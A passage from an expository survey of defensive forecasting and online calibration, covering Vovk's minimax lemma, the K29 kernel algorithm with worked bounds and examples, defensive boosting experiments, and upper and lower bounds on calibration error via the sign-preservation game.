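Vovk gives a short proof of the lemma in *Predictions as statements and decisions*. Suppose the adversary draws the sequence from a distribution $Q$. If the forecaster knew $Q$, she could announce $P = Q$ and hold Skeptic's average payment to 1. Ky Fan's minimax theorem provides one distribution $P$ that does so against every $Q$. Since $Q$ may put all its probability on a single sequence, the payment is at most 1 on every sequence. Hart's argument for randomised calibration begins the same way, but here semicontinuity makes a random draw unnecessary. Semicontinuity also explains why the lemma does not contradict Oakes's theorem that no distribution stays calibrated on every sequence, since his example depends on an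 abrupt reaction to the forecast.

One can even apply the lemma to a universal test, which is as strict as every other computable test of this kind up to a constant factor. The result is a neutral measure, a distribution under which every sequence counts as random. But Péter Gács showed that, under his definition of a test, neutral measures in general cannot be computed, even by approximation from above or below.

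The game version gives up universality, but in return it turns a single computable betting strategy into a computable forecaster. This forecaster needs to give only one probability at a time, and none for the side information, whereas Levin's would have to assign probabilities in advance to everything she might learn.

### More than two outcomes

If tomorrow may bring sun, rain or snow, a forecast consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. It is a point $f$ in a triangle whose corners are the forecasts that give one outcome probability 1. Skeptic now chooses a number of tickets for each outcome, so his stake $S(f)$ is a vector. If the outcome is the corner $y$, he gains $S(f)\cdot(y - f)$. The forecaster needs a point $f$ at which this gain is zero or negative for all three corners.

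In *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues prove that if $S$ is continuous, there is always a forecast at which Skeptic cannot gain, whatever the outcome. Moving from each forecast $f$ to $f + S(f)$, and then to the nearest point of the triangle, defines a continuous map from the triangle to itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, this map sends some $f$ to itself, so that $f$ is the point of the triangle nearest to $f + S(f)$. If Skeptic could gain at a corner $y$, moving a little from $f$ towards $y$ would bring us nearer to $f + S(f)$, which is impossible. With two outcomes, the triangle becomes the interval from 0 to 1, and the argument reduces to the three cases above. For outcomes with infinitely many dimensions, such as a whole temperature curve, a more general fixed point theorem replaces Brouwer's.

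Levin's own proof, which Vovk reproduces, assigns to each outcome the set of forecasts at which Skeptic would not profit if that outcome happened. Every forecast belongs to at least one of these sets, because a bet at fair prices cannot win on all outcomes. A theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz shows that the sets have a forecast in common, and the forecaster announces it.

Neither proof tells her how to find the point. Halving works on an interval but not on a triangle, and Vovk and colleagues called their result an existence theorem and asked for efficient methods. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, trace the difficulty to the fact that the exact problem includes finding Nash equilibria of two-player games. They therefore let the forecaster draw $f$ at random and require only that, for every possible outcome $z$,

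$$\mathbb E\big[S(f)\cdot(z - f)\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

The forecaster can find such a distribution by running a low-regret learning method on an imaginary game before each forecast. At step $k$ the method proposes a forecast $f_k$, and the reward for any choice $z$ is $S(f_k)\cdot z$. Low regret means that no fixed $z$ would have had a much higher average reward than the proposals, so the average of $S(f_k)\cdot(z - f_k)$ is at most slightly above zero for every $z$. The forecaster then picks one of the proposals at random. Farina and Perdomo also use a faster method whose running time grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

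Defensive forecasting can handle complicated forecasts. In one example, the forecaster gives a joint distribution for the amount of rain in all 50 US states each day. Skeptic can test both the average rainfall forecast for each state and the forecast of how rainfall in pairs of states varies together, so the forecaster must account for the fact that a storm in Massachusetts will probably also reach Rhode Island. For a large family of such tests, the average error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

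### Arbitrary tests and randomised forecasts

With two outcomes, Forecaster can also defeat Skeptics whose stakes are not continuous by using a random draw. Vovk and Shafer worked on this randomized version first. It was first posted in June 2003, over a year before *Defensive Forecasting*, according to the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers*.

In Vovk and Shafer's game, Skeptic may announce any bounded stake function $S_t$. The forecaster then chooses a probability distribution from which to draw her forecast, and the adversary picks the outcome without seeing the forecast drawn. Vovk and Shafer apply the minimax theorem to each round separately, as Fudenberg and Levine did for calibration. The theorem gives the forecaster a distribution over a fine grid of forecasts that limits Skeptic's expected gain in round $t$ to $\varepsilon/2^t$, whether it rains or not. So his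 expected gain over the whole game is at most $\varepsilon$.

Vovk and Shafer describe the random draws themselves in terms of betting. The forecaster starts with capital $F_0 = 1$ and bets against the device that makes the draws. On each round she uses a bet that pays Skeptic's actual gain minus $\varepsilon/2^t$, scaled down by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. If the device works properly, this bet is fair or unfavourable to her. Adding up the rounds gives

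$$K_t \le (1+\varepsilon)\,F_t \quad \text{for every } t .$$

If Skeptic multiplies his capital by 145, the forecaster multiplies hers by almost as much, which is nearly as strong evidence against the randomness of the draws as Skeptic's gain is against the forecasts. If the draws are truly random, the probability that Skeptic ever reaches capital $C$ is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/C$, nearly the same limit as if the forecasts were the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra guaranteed calibration in the long run. This result holds after any number of rounds and covers every test that Skeptic can express as a betting strategy with bounded stakes, including the law of the iterated logarithm.

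Vovk later derived the randomised version from the continuous one. If Skeptic's stake function has jumps, the forecaster smooths it by replacing the stake at each price with a weighted average of the stakes at neighbouring points on a fine grid. The smoothed function is continuous, so she can find a price at which Skeptic cannot gain from it. She then announces one of that price's neighbouring grid points, drawn at random with the weights as probabilities. Since the neighbours are close together, Skeptic's expected gain against the draw is almost the same as his gain from the smoothed stake, which is at most zero.

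If Skeptic stakes $+2$ at 30% and $-3$ at 40%, Forecaster draws 30% with probability 0.6 and 40% with probability 0.4. Foster and Hart's forecast hedging uses the same probabilities for gaps of $+2$ and $-3$. Vovk proves that the forecasts in the draw can be as close together as Forecaster likes, and that she never needs more of them than there are possible outcomes.

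## Choosing the test with kernels and side information

A defensive forecaster's probabilities are only as good as the tests she chooses to pass. If she defends only against a test of overall bias, she ends up predicting that each day's weather will match the previous day's. With a kernel, which measures how similar two forecasts are, she can defend against infinitely many tests at once and still find each forecast by a short calculation.

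### The K29 algorithm

The Skeptic who tests calibration with continuous weights $I_1, I_2, \dots$ has a buying and a selling account for each weight. Write $r_i = y_i - p_i$ for the residuals and $G_j = \sum_{i<t} I_j(p_i)\, r_i$ for their weighted sum so far. If he stakes only a very small fraction $\varepsilon$ of his capital, past rounds have multiplied the two accounts by about $1 + \varepsilon G_j$ and $1 - \varepsilon G_j$, so together they stake an amount nearly proportional to $G_j I_j(p)$. Adding up all the weights and changing the order of summation gives

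$$S_t(p) = \sum_j I_j(p) \sum_{i<t} I_j(p_i)\, r_i = \sum_{i<t} K(p, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i), \qquad K(p,p') = \sum_j I_j(p)\, I_j(p').$$

The function $K$, called the kernel, is large if some weight covers both forecasts and small if none does. If the weights are closely spaced bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, $K$ is nearly proportional to the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-(p-p')^2/4\sigma^2)$.

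Vovk and colleagues named the algorithm that defends against this stake K29, after a 1929 proof by Kolmogorov. The forecaster finds a root of $S_t$ by repeatedly halving the interval $[0, 1]$, or announces 0 or 1 if there is no root. At a root $p$, her past residuals sum to zero when each is weighted by the similarity of its forecast to $p$, so her record shows no bias at the probability she chooses.

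### The square-root bound

The kernel above is the dot product $K(p,p') = \Phi(p)\cdot\Phi(p')$, where $\Phi(p)$ is the vector with entries $I_1(p), I_2(p), \dots$. In general, a kernel is a symmetric function for which $\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\lambda_j K(p_i,p_j)$ is never negative. Every such function can be written as a dot product, though the vectors may have infinitely many entries.

Let $R_t = r_1\Phi(p_1) + \dots + r_t\Phi(p_t)$. Then $S_t(p) = \Phi(p)\cdot R_{t-1}$, and expanding the square gives

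$$|R_t|^2 = |R_{t-1}|^2 + 2\,r_t\,S_t(p_t) + r_t^2\,K(p_t,p_t).$$

The middle term is twice what Skeptic would gain from the stake $S_t$, so the choice of $p_t$ keeps it at or below zero. If $K(p,p)$ is at most $c$ for every $p$, then $|R_t|^2$ grows by at most $c$ each round, so $|R_T|^2 \le cT$.

Now take any test function of the form $f(p) = v\cdot\Phi(p)$. Its weighted sum of residuals is $v\cdot R_T$, which cannot exceed the product of the two lengths:

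$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)\Big| \;\le\; \|f\|\,\sqrt{cT}.$$

Here $\|f\|$, the norm of $f$, is the length of the shortest vector $v$ that produces $f$. The bound holds for all such functions simultaneously but is weaker for those with a larger norm.

Vovk halves the bound with a variant called K29\*, which adds $\tfrac12 K(p,p)(1-2p)$ to $S_t(p)$. This term pulls forecasts towards 50%. Because an outcome is either 0 or 1,

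$$r_t^2 = p_t(1-p_t) + (1-2p_t)\,r_t .$$

The new term accounts for the last part of this expression, so each round adds at most $p_t(1-p_t)K(p_t,p_t)$ to the squared length. Therefore $|R_T|^2 \le cT/4$.

Vovk also proves that no forecaster can guarantee a smaller $|R_T|^2$ than the sum of these terms. If it rained with probability $p_t$, the squared length would rise by $p_t(1-p_t)K(p_t,p_t)$ on average, so one of the two outcomes must raise it by at least that much, and the adversary can choose that outcome. This result applies to the length for a given kernel and does not determine how fast the smooth calibration error must grow.

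### The constant for smooth calibration

Vovk recommends a kernel that requires no choice of width. The Fermi–Sobolev norm of a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is given by

$$\|f\|^2 = \Big(\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp\Big)^2 + \int_0^1 f'(p)^2\,dp ,$$

and its kernel is

$$K(p,p') = \tfrac12\min(p,p')^2 + \tfrac12\min(1-p,\,1-p')^2 + \tfrac56 .$$

The test functions in the smooth calibration error are bounded by 1 and have slope at most 1. Each of the two terms in $\|f\|^2$ is therefore at most 1, and the norm is at most $\sqrt2$. Since $K(p,p) = p^2 - p + \tfrac43$ is at most $\tfrac43$, K29 guarantees

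$$\text{smooth error} \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\sqrt{\tfrac43\,T} = \sqrt{\tfrac83\,T} \approx 1.63\sqrt T .$$

Perdomo and Recht give the K29 bound as $\sqrt{2T}$, which omits the factor $\tfrac43$ from the kernel. With K29\* the bound is $\sqrt{2T/3}$, or about $0.82\sqrt T$. Over 10,000 rounds, the smooth error is at most about 163 with K29 and 82 with K29\*, whatever the adversary does.

### Five rounds against a contrarian

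Suppose the adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and the forecaster uses K29 with the Fermi–Sobolev kernel. On the first round, $S_1$ is zero everywhere, so she can choose any forecast, and she chooses 50%.

| Round | Stake function $S_t$ | Forecast | Outcome | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zero everywhere | 0.5 | dry | −0.5 |
| 2 | negative everywhere | 0 | rain | +1 |
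| 3 | positive everywhere | 1 | dry | −1 |
| 4 | zero at 0.0207 | 0.0207 | rain | +0.979 |
| 5 | zero at 0.843 | 0.843 | dry | −0.843 |

On the second round $S_2(p) = -\tfrac12 K(p,\tfrac12)$, which is negative because this kernel is always positive. The rain that follows has a larger residual and makes $S_3$ positive everywhere. On the fourth round, for $p$ up to one half,

$$S_4(p) = -\tfrac12 K(p,\tfrac12) + K(p,0) - K(p,1) = \tfrac1{48} - p - \tfrac{p^2}{4},$$

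which is zero at $p = 2\big(\sqrt{49/48}-1\big) \approx 0.0207$. The rain on that round then moves the root up to 0.843. The next two forecasts are about 0.30 and 0.64.

These forecasts are extreme at first. After five rounds the l1 calibration error is 4.32 out of a possible 5, and the smooth error is about 1.94, below its guaranteed maximum of 3.65. K29\*'s forecasts are less extreme, and its second forecast against the same adversary is about 11% instead of 0%.

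The test function $f(p) = \tfrac12 - p$ explains why later forecasts close in on one half. It is positive at forecasts below one half, where every residual is positive, and negative above one half, where every residual is negative. No residual is smaller than one half in absolute value, so each round adds at least $\tfrac12|p_t - \tfrac12|$ to the weighted sum. This function has norm 1, and the bound therefore gives

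$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big|p_t - \tfrac12\big| \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\tfrac43\,T} \approx 2.31\sqrt T .$$

After 10,000 rounds the average distance from one half is at most 2.3 percentage points, and after a million at most 0.23.

The total residual is also at most $\sqrt{4T/3}$, so wet and dry days occur almost equally often. Their residuals therefore nearly cancel in every continuous test, but the l1 error is still at least $T/2$.

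### Kernel width and the 2005 experiments

A Gaussian kernel requires a choice of width $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a past forecast two percentage points away counts for 37% as much as an identical one, and a forecast five points away counts for 0.2%. A very wide kernel treats all forecasts as similar, so $S_t$ becomes the plain sum of past residuals and the forecaster goes back to repeating yesterday's weather. A very narrow kernel tests finer distinctions between forecasts, but it needs many rounds before enough forecasts fall close together.

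Vovk proves that K29\* with a Gaussian kernel of any width makes the average weighted residual converge to zero for every continuous test function. This works because combinations of even wide bell curves can approximate any continuous function, though functions with fine detail then have enormous norms. The width still affects how soon the guarantee becomes useful.

Vovk and colleagues tried K29 with $\sigma = 0.01$ on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, the method of Dawid's coin-tossing forecaster. The researchers then appended 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones to the sequence.

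K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. They climbed when the ones began, but slowed around 50%. Laplace's rule gives every past round equal weight, so if half of the random bits were ones, its forecast would still be about 25% after the 1,000 zeros and only 50% after the 1,000 ones. K29 adapts faster because a run of zeros leaves negative residuals around the current forecast and pushes the root lower. The paper plots a single run and gives no scores, so the result is evidence that K29 adapts to change, but little evidence of its accuracy on real data.

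For the Fermi–Sobolev kernel, Vovk gives an explicit bound on the error within a range of forecasts. Let $f$ be his soft version of an interval of width $w$, with edges that each fall from 1 to 0 over a distance $2\epsilon$. K29\* then ensures

$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)\Big| \;\le\; \frac1{\sqrt3}\sqrt{\Big(\frac1\epsilon + w^2\Big)T} .$$

For forecasts between 25% and 35%, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about 5,800 after a million rounds. If 200,000 of the forecasts fall in that range, their average residual is at most about 2.9 percentage points. The bound is informative only if the number of forecasts in the range is much larger than $\sqrt T$.

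### Adding side information

If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated but ignores an obvious pattern. In Vovk's terms, her forecasts lack resolution. Forecasts with good resolution also match the observed frequencies among days with similar side information, in this case among odd-numbered days and among even-numbered days.

K29 can use side information $x_t$ if the kernel compares pairs:

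$$S_t(p) = \sum_{i<t} K\big((p,x_t),(p_i,x_i)\big)\,(y_i-p_i).$$

The proof of the bound stays the same. The kernel must be continuous in the forecast, but the side information can be anything the forecaster can define a similarity for, such as the season or a set of measurements.

She can combine a kernel for forecasts with one for side information by adding or multiplying them. Adding them checks calibration and resolution separately, and forecasts can pass both checks while being badly wrong on particular kinds of day:

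| Forecast | Summer | Winter | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 of 10 days rainy | 1 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| 70% | 5 of 10 days rainy | 9 of 10 | 14 of 20 |

Each forecast matches the observed frequency of rain over the year, and in each season the forecasts add up to ten, the number of days on which it rained. Yet in summer it rained equally often after both forecasts. Multiplying the kernels detects this, because a past day then counts only if both its forecast and its season resemble today's. Vovk calls the corresponding property calibration-cum-resolution.

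Finer checks require more data. Suppose the side information consists of $k$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the forecaster multiplies together one Fermi–Sobolev kernel for each number and one for the forecast. The largest value of $K$ is then $(4/3)^{k+1}$. With ten numbers, this makes the bound for an ordinary calibration test about 4.2 times larger. The bound grows much more for tests restricted to a small range of each number. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, each restricted number multiplies the bound by about 5, so restricting three multiplies it by about 140.

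If only a few groups of days matter, the forecaster can test those directly. Foster and Kakade, in *Calibration via Regression*, predict outcomes by regression on $d$ indicators, one for each group, plus the forecast itself. The forecast appears on both sides of the equation, so the algorithm has to find a value that reproduces itself. If group $i$ occurs on $T_i$ of the $T$ rounds, its total residual is at most

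$$2\sqrt{(T_i+1)(d+1)\ln(T+1)} .$$

Ordinary regression without the extra variable has no such guarantee. If the first half of the days are dry and the second half wet, forecasting the running average leaves a total residual of about $0.35\,T$.

K29 with the same $d+1$ variables has the bound $\sqrt{(d+1)T}$ for groups of every size. Foster and Kakade's bound is smaller for groups with fewer than about $T/(4\ln T)$ rounds. Over a million rounds, these groups occur less than once every 55 rounds on average.

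Like the forecaster who repeats the last outcome, K29\* can do better than the true probabilities on the tests it defends against. If the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, their total residual will repeatedly exceed any fixed multiple of $\sqrt T$, by the law of the iterated logarithm. With a constant kernel, the total residual of K29\* never exceeds $\tfrac12\sqrt T$. Vovk has little doubt that the true probabilities would be more useful, so they must be better in some other respect. He leaves open what that respect is, and calls the question the puzzle of the iterated logarithm.

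### Rounding to recover ordinary calibration

A forecaster with a small smooth error can get a small l1 error by rounding her forecasts at random. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, suggest that she publish a precise forecast and leave the rounding to her audience. Someone who wants two decimal places would round 0.8606 to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and to 0.86 otherwise. As with any randomised forecast, the adversary must not see the rounded value before choosing the outcome.

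The probabilities must make the rounded forecast correct on average. On a grid with spacing 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 should become 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, since

$$0.8\times0.90 + 0.2\times0.85 = 0.89 .$$

The rule printed in Perdomo and Recht's tutorial swaps the two probabilities, which would give an average of 0.86.

Rounding works because it turns a sharp test into a continuous one. On a grid with spacing $1/N$, a forecast $p$ goes to the grid value $g$ with probability

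$$w_g(p) = \max\big(0,\; 1 - N|p-g|\big).$$

The function $w_g(p)$ is tent-shaped, with its peak at $g$. The expected sum of the original residuals over the rounds assigned to $g$ is $\sum_t w_g(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$. This is a continuous test of the kind that K29 keeps small.

Two further errors contribute to the l1 error of the rounded forecasts. Rounding can move a forecast by almost $1/N$, but the average movement is at most $1/(2N)$, so rounding adds at most $T/(2N)$ in total. Randomness in the draws adds at most $\sqrt{(N+1)T/2}$ on average.

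The total depends strongly on the kernel. The natural choice here is the one built from the tents themselves, $K(p,p') = \sum_g w_g(p)\,w_g(p')$, which never exceeds 1. The squares of the $N+1$ weighted sums then add up to at most $T$, so their absolute values add up to at most $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, and

$$\text{expected l1 error} \;\le\; \sqrt{(N+1)T} + \sqrt{\tfrac12(N+1)T} + \frac{T}{2N} .$$

With whole percentages and a million rounds, this is about 22,000, or 0.022 per round. Taking $N$ close to $T^{1/3}$ gives a total of order $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as in Hart's minimax proof.

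The Fermi–Sobolev kernel gives a weaker result, because a function that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ on neighbouring grid points is so steep that its norm is about $2N$. Even with the best choice of $N$, the same argument bounds the total error only at order $T^{3/4}$, or about 0.07 per round after a million rounds. Perdomo and Recht obtain $T^{2/3}$ with this kernel, but for the error at each grid value separately, not for the total.

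### Computing cost

On round $t$, each evaluation of $S_t$ sums $t-1$ terms, and bisection needs perhaps twenty evaluations. A game of 10,000 rounds therefore takes about a billion kernel evaluations. A computer can do this easily, but the work grows with the square of the number of rounds. If $\Phi$ has only $d$ entries, the forecaster can store the vector $R_{t-1}$ and update it after each outcome, so each evaluation takes about $d$ steps on any round.

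The Fermi–Sobolev kernel has infinitely many features, but a similar shortcut works when there is no side information. Between two neighbouring past forecasts, $S_t$ is a quadratic function of $p$. Its coefficients depend only on a few running totals over the past forecasts below $p$ and those above it, so keeping the forecasts sorted makes each evaluation fast. Foster and Hart instead give a deterministic method for weak calibration that uses only a fixed number of recent rounds.

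The difficulty is more fundamental when there are many possible outcomes. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* shows that any method achieving weak calibration at every precision $\varepsilon$, in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of outcomes, would also yield a fast randomised way to find Nash equilibria in two-player games, which most researchers think impossible. This is consistent with the $\sqrt T$ guarantee that Farina and Perdomo achieve in polynomial time in *Defensive Generation*, because their bound depends on the norm of the test function, and functions that single out a small region of a high-dimensional space have very large norms.

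### Learning which test to defend against

K29 can also be seen as a contest between the forecaster and a learning algorithm that searches for flaws in her record. Before each round the learner proposes the test $S_t$, based on past residuals, and she chooses a forecast at which that test cannot gain. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, show that any low-regret learner can take this role. Suppose it proposes the tests $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and the forecaster ensures that $h_t(p_t)\,r_t \le 0$ on every round. Low regret means that no fixed test $h$ would have gained much more than the proposed tests did, so

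$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(p_t)\,r_t \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t(p_t)\,r_t + \text{regret} \;\le\; \text{regret}.$$

The tests may also depend on side information. If outcomes arrive late, or some are never revealed, the forecaster can use a learner designed for that situation.

*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) applies this idea to boosting, which combines many weak prediction rules into a strong one. A weak rule $h$ assigns each $x$ a number between $-1$ (dry) and $+1$ (rain). The paper's Defensive Booster runs one learner, which proposes a value $\hat h_t$ based on these rules. Defending against the test based on $\hat h_t$ alone would produce only forecasts of 0% and 100%, because its stake does not depend on the forecast. The algorithm therefore also tests whether the residuals are correlated with the forecasts. On the scale $\mu = 2p-1$, the combined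 stake is linear, $a + b\mu$, so finding the root takes one division.

If the forecasts pass these tests, no weak rule is strongly correlated with the residuals. Now imagine that the forecaster guesses "rain" with probability $p_t$ each day. Her guess is wrong with probability $|y_t-p_t|$. Weight each day by this number, and write rain as $+1$ and dry as $-1$. The weighted outcome is then

$$|y_t-p_t|\,(2y_t-1) = y_t-p_t ,$$

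which is exactly the residual. So no weak rule does much better than guessing on the days that she tends to get wrong. Boosting theory assumes the opposite, that under every weighting not concentrated on too few days, some rule beats guessing by a margin $\gamma$. If that assumption holds, her mistakes cannot stay frequent, and her error rate falls to $\varepsilon$ after roughly $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ rounds. Without the assumption, her Brier score is still close to that of the best weighted combination of rules whose weights are not too large.

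Noarov and Roth tested both guarantees on artificial data, with 3,000 rounds and 20 repetitions. One data set had 200 weak rules in 100 opposite pairs. A hidden set contained one rule from each pair. On half the rounds, all 100 rules in this set were correct, and on each of the remaining rounds, exactly 58 were. The Defensive Booster misclassified 0.26% of rounds, compared with 0.41% to 0.68% for three boosting methods designed for classification, 3.3% for online gradient boosting, and 18% for a single classifier.

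In the other data set, 65% of outcomes followed a noisy linear rule and the rest were coin tosses. Online gradient boosting had the lowest Brier score, 0.1933, followed by the Defensive Booster at 0.1965. The classification boosters scored between 0.2467 and 0.2963.

They also ran the methods on four real data sets in their recorded order. These concerned whether bank customers would accept an offer, whether electricity prices would rise, whether flights would be late and whether an office was occupied. The table shows average Brier scores, for which lower is better:

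| Data | Defensive Booster (1 learner) | Single regression learner | Gradient boosting (100 learners) | Best classification booster (100 learners) | All four boosters combined (400 learners) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.0800 | 0.0845 | 0.0791 | 0.1026 | 0.0790 |
| Electricity | 0.0772 | 0.1957 | 0.1516 | 0.1007 | 0.1006 |
| Airlines | 0.2094 | 0.2190 | 0.2094 | 0.2354 | 0.2094 |
| Occupancy | 0.0071 | 0.0396 | 0.0159 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |

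The 100-learner methods took 20 to 66 times as long per round. Noarov and Roth fixed all settings in advance instead of tuning them to each data set, which makes the comparison more convincing, but it covers only four data sets. The Defensive Booster was clearly best on two, tied on one and slightly behind on the other. Its low Brier scores do not guarantee calibration, because the test it applies to its own forecasts is much weaker than a calibration test.

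A second version of the algorithm runs several copies of the learner over different time spans, so that its guarantees hold on every stretch of the data. It used 16 to 20 copies on these data sets and was still 3 to 10 times faster than the 100-learner methods. It improved on the basic version on the electricity, airlines and occupancy data sets.

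## How fast calibration error can be made to shrink

Hart's minimax proof limits the l1 calibration error to $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. For two decades nobody could prove a better rate or show that an adversary can force an error that grows faster than $\sqrt T$. Since 2020 researchers have narrowed this gap, and they have closed it for the smooth calibration error and the calibration distance.

The table gives total errors over $T$ rounds and leaves out most constant and logarithmic factors. The adversary chooses each outcome without seeing the current forecast.

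| Measure | Error the forecaster can guarantee | Error the adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| l1 error | $T^{2/3}$ (1998), slightly less (2024), $T^{0.662942288}$ (October 2026) | $T^{0.528}$ (2020), $T^{0.54389}$ (2024) |
| $T$ times the calibration score | $T^{1/3}$ (2021) | $T^{0.087}$ (2024) |
| Smooth error | $\sqrt T$ (by 2024) | $T^{1/3}$ (2024), $\sqrt T$ (November 2026) |
| Calibration distance | $\sqrt T$ (2024), $2\sqrt T + 1$ without randomising (2024) | $T^{1/3}$ (2024), $\sqrt T$ (November 2026) |

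The lower bound for the calibration score follows from the one for the l1 error, because the square of the average l1 error never exceeds the score.

If every constant were 1, these rates would give the following totals:

| Rate | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $T^{2/3}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| $T^{0.662942288}$ | 97 | 9,500 |
| $T^{0.54389}$ | 43 | 1,830 |
| $\sqrt T$ | 32 | 1,000 |

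If the constant factors are 1, a total error that grows as $T^{2/3}$ gives an average error of 0.01 after a million rounds, and one that grows as $\sqrt T$ gives 0.001. The true constants may be far from 1, so these numbers are useful only for comparing the rates.

### Keeping old errors from cancelling

If it rains with probability 50% every day and the forecaster always says 50%, luck alone leaves an l1 error of order $\sqrt T$. An adversary cannot force a larger order of error just by dividing the game into $T^{1/3}$ equal stretches and raising the chance of rain a little from each stretch to the next. A forecaster who always states the true chance has an error of about $T^{1/3}$ from luck in each stretch, or $T^{2/3}$ in all. But if she announces the overall average every day, the early dry days cancel the late wet ones, and the error is only of order $\sqrt T$.

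Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, found two ways to prevent such cancellations. One is to stop early. The forecaster who always announces the average has a large error partway through the game, before the wet days arrive. If the l1 error at some moment is $B$, either the positive residual totals or the negative ones make up at least half of it. If the positive ones do, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on. No later residual can be negative, so the final error is at least $B/2$. If the negative totals are larger, the adversary keeps every remaining day dry.

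The other is sidestepping. If a stretch with a 50% chance of rain leaves too many rainy days in the 50% group, the adversary raises the chance to 75%. The forecaster cannot repair the 50% group, since any day she adds to it will probably be rainy. If the 75% group then ends up with too few rainy days, the adversary moves to 62.5%, halfway between. Repeatedly halving the range this way preserves every error, but after about $\log_2 T$ stretches the remaining range is narrower than $1/T$, and the forecaster can use a single value for the rest of the game. Sidestepping therefore forces an error of only about $\sqrt{T\log T}$. To use more stretches, the adversary has to let some old errors cancel.

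### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant turned this trade-off into a board game. The board is a row of empty cells, which stand for chances of rain that increase from left to right. A pointer plays the adversary's part and a labeler plays the forecaster's. Each round has three steps:

1. The pointer chooses an empty cell or ends the game.
2. All minus signs to the left of that cell and all plus signs to its right disappear.
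3. The labeler writes a plus or a minus in the cell.

The pointer wants as many signs as possible on the board at the end, and the labeler wants as few as possible. In the original game, the pointer may choose each cell only once.

Here are four moves on a board with seven cells, for chances of 20%, 30% and so on up to 80%:

| Move | Pointer chooses | Labeler writes | Signs on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
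| 1 | 50% | + | 50%+ |
| 2 | 70% | − | 50%+, 70%− |
| 3 | 60% | + | 50%+, 60%+, 70%− |
| 4 | 80% | − | 50%+, 60%+, 80%− |

The first three moves follow the halving strategy and preserve every sign. No cell is left between the plus at 60% and the minus at 70%, so the fourth move has to delete at least one sign. The pointer chooses 80%, which deletes one minus, because choosing 20%, 30% or 40% would have deleted both pluses.

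Each move represents a long stretch of days with that chance of rain. A plus means it rained more often than the forecasts near that value implied, and a minus means it rained less often. In the fourth stretch the chance of rain is 80%, so the forecaster can say 70% on some days. The residuals on those days average $+0.1$ and gradually make up the shortage of rain in the 70% group, so the minus disappears. She cannot repair the 50% and 60% groups, which already have too much rain. Every sign left at the end is an error she had no chance to cancel.

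The pointer can preserve eight signs in eight moves on a board of 255 cells by halving. Nesting such boards inside one another lets the pointer preserve more than 20 signs in 64 moves on $255^2 = 65{,}025$ cells, where halving alone would preserve 15. With further nesting, the number of surviving signs grows as a power of the board size rather than as its logarithm.

To convert this into calibration error, suppose that $k^\beta$ signs survive after $k^\alpha$ moves on $k$ cells. Each stretch lasts $T/k^\alpha$ days, and a surviving sign is worth about the luck in one stretch, $\sqrt{T/k^\alpha}$. The forecaster could avoid playing along by making forecasts at least about $1/k$ away from the true chance. If she does so for much of a stretch, she builds up an error of order $T/k^{\alpha+1}$, which the adversary can preserve by stopping early. He can therefore force roughly the smaller of

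$$k^\beta\sqrt{T/k^\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T/k^{\alpha+1}.$$

Choosing $k$ to make them equal gives an error of about $T^c$ with $c = (2\beta+1)/(\alpha+2\beta+2)$. The nested boards have $\alpha \approx 0.375$ and $\beta \approx 0.271$, so $c$ is slightly above 0.528.

Even if a constant fraction of the signs survived $k$ moves, this conversion would give only $T^{3/5}$. In *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) improved the exponent to $(\beta+1)/(\alpha+2)$, which would be $2/3$ in that case. They also proved the current lower bound of $T^{0.54389}$, using an adversary who fixes all outcomes before the first round.

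### From the game to better forecasts

Dagan and colleagues also used the game to improve the forecaster's guarantee. In their version, the pointer may return to a cell whose sign has disappeared, and the labeler chooses which removable signs to delete. They proved that if the labeler can limit the number of surviving signs to order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ after $n$ moves on $n$ cells, a forecaster can limit the l1 error to order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$.

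Like Hart, they first suppose that the forecaster knows each day's chance of rain, and then remove this assumption with the minimax theorem. The forecaster looks for a past error that she can reduce, such as an excess of rain on days when she announced a particular value above today's chance. If she finds one, she announces the same value again. Otherwise she announces a value slightly above or below today's chance, so that the new error has the sign that the labeler would write, which makes the error easier to cancel later.

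The labeler splits the board in half, then splits each half again, and so on. If the pointer keeps moving between the halves, his moves repeatedly delete minuses on the left and pluses on the right. The hard case is when the pointer plays in the left half for a long time and then stays in the right half. His first move to the right deletes all the minuses in the left half, but the pluses there survive. The labeler then favours minuses in the right half, which reduces the number of new pluses. The deleted minuses leave room for the extra ones.

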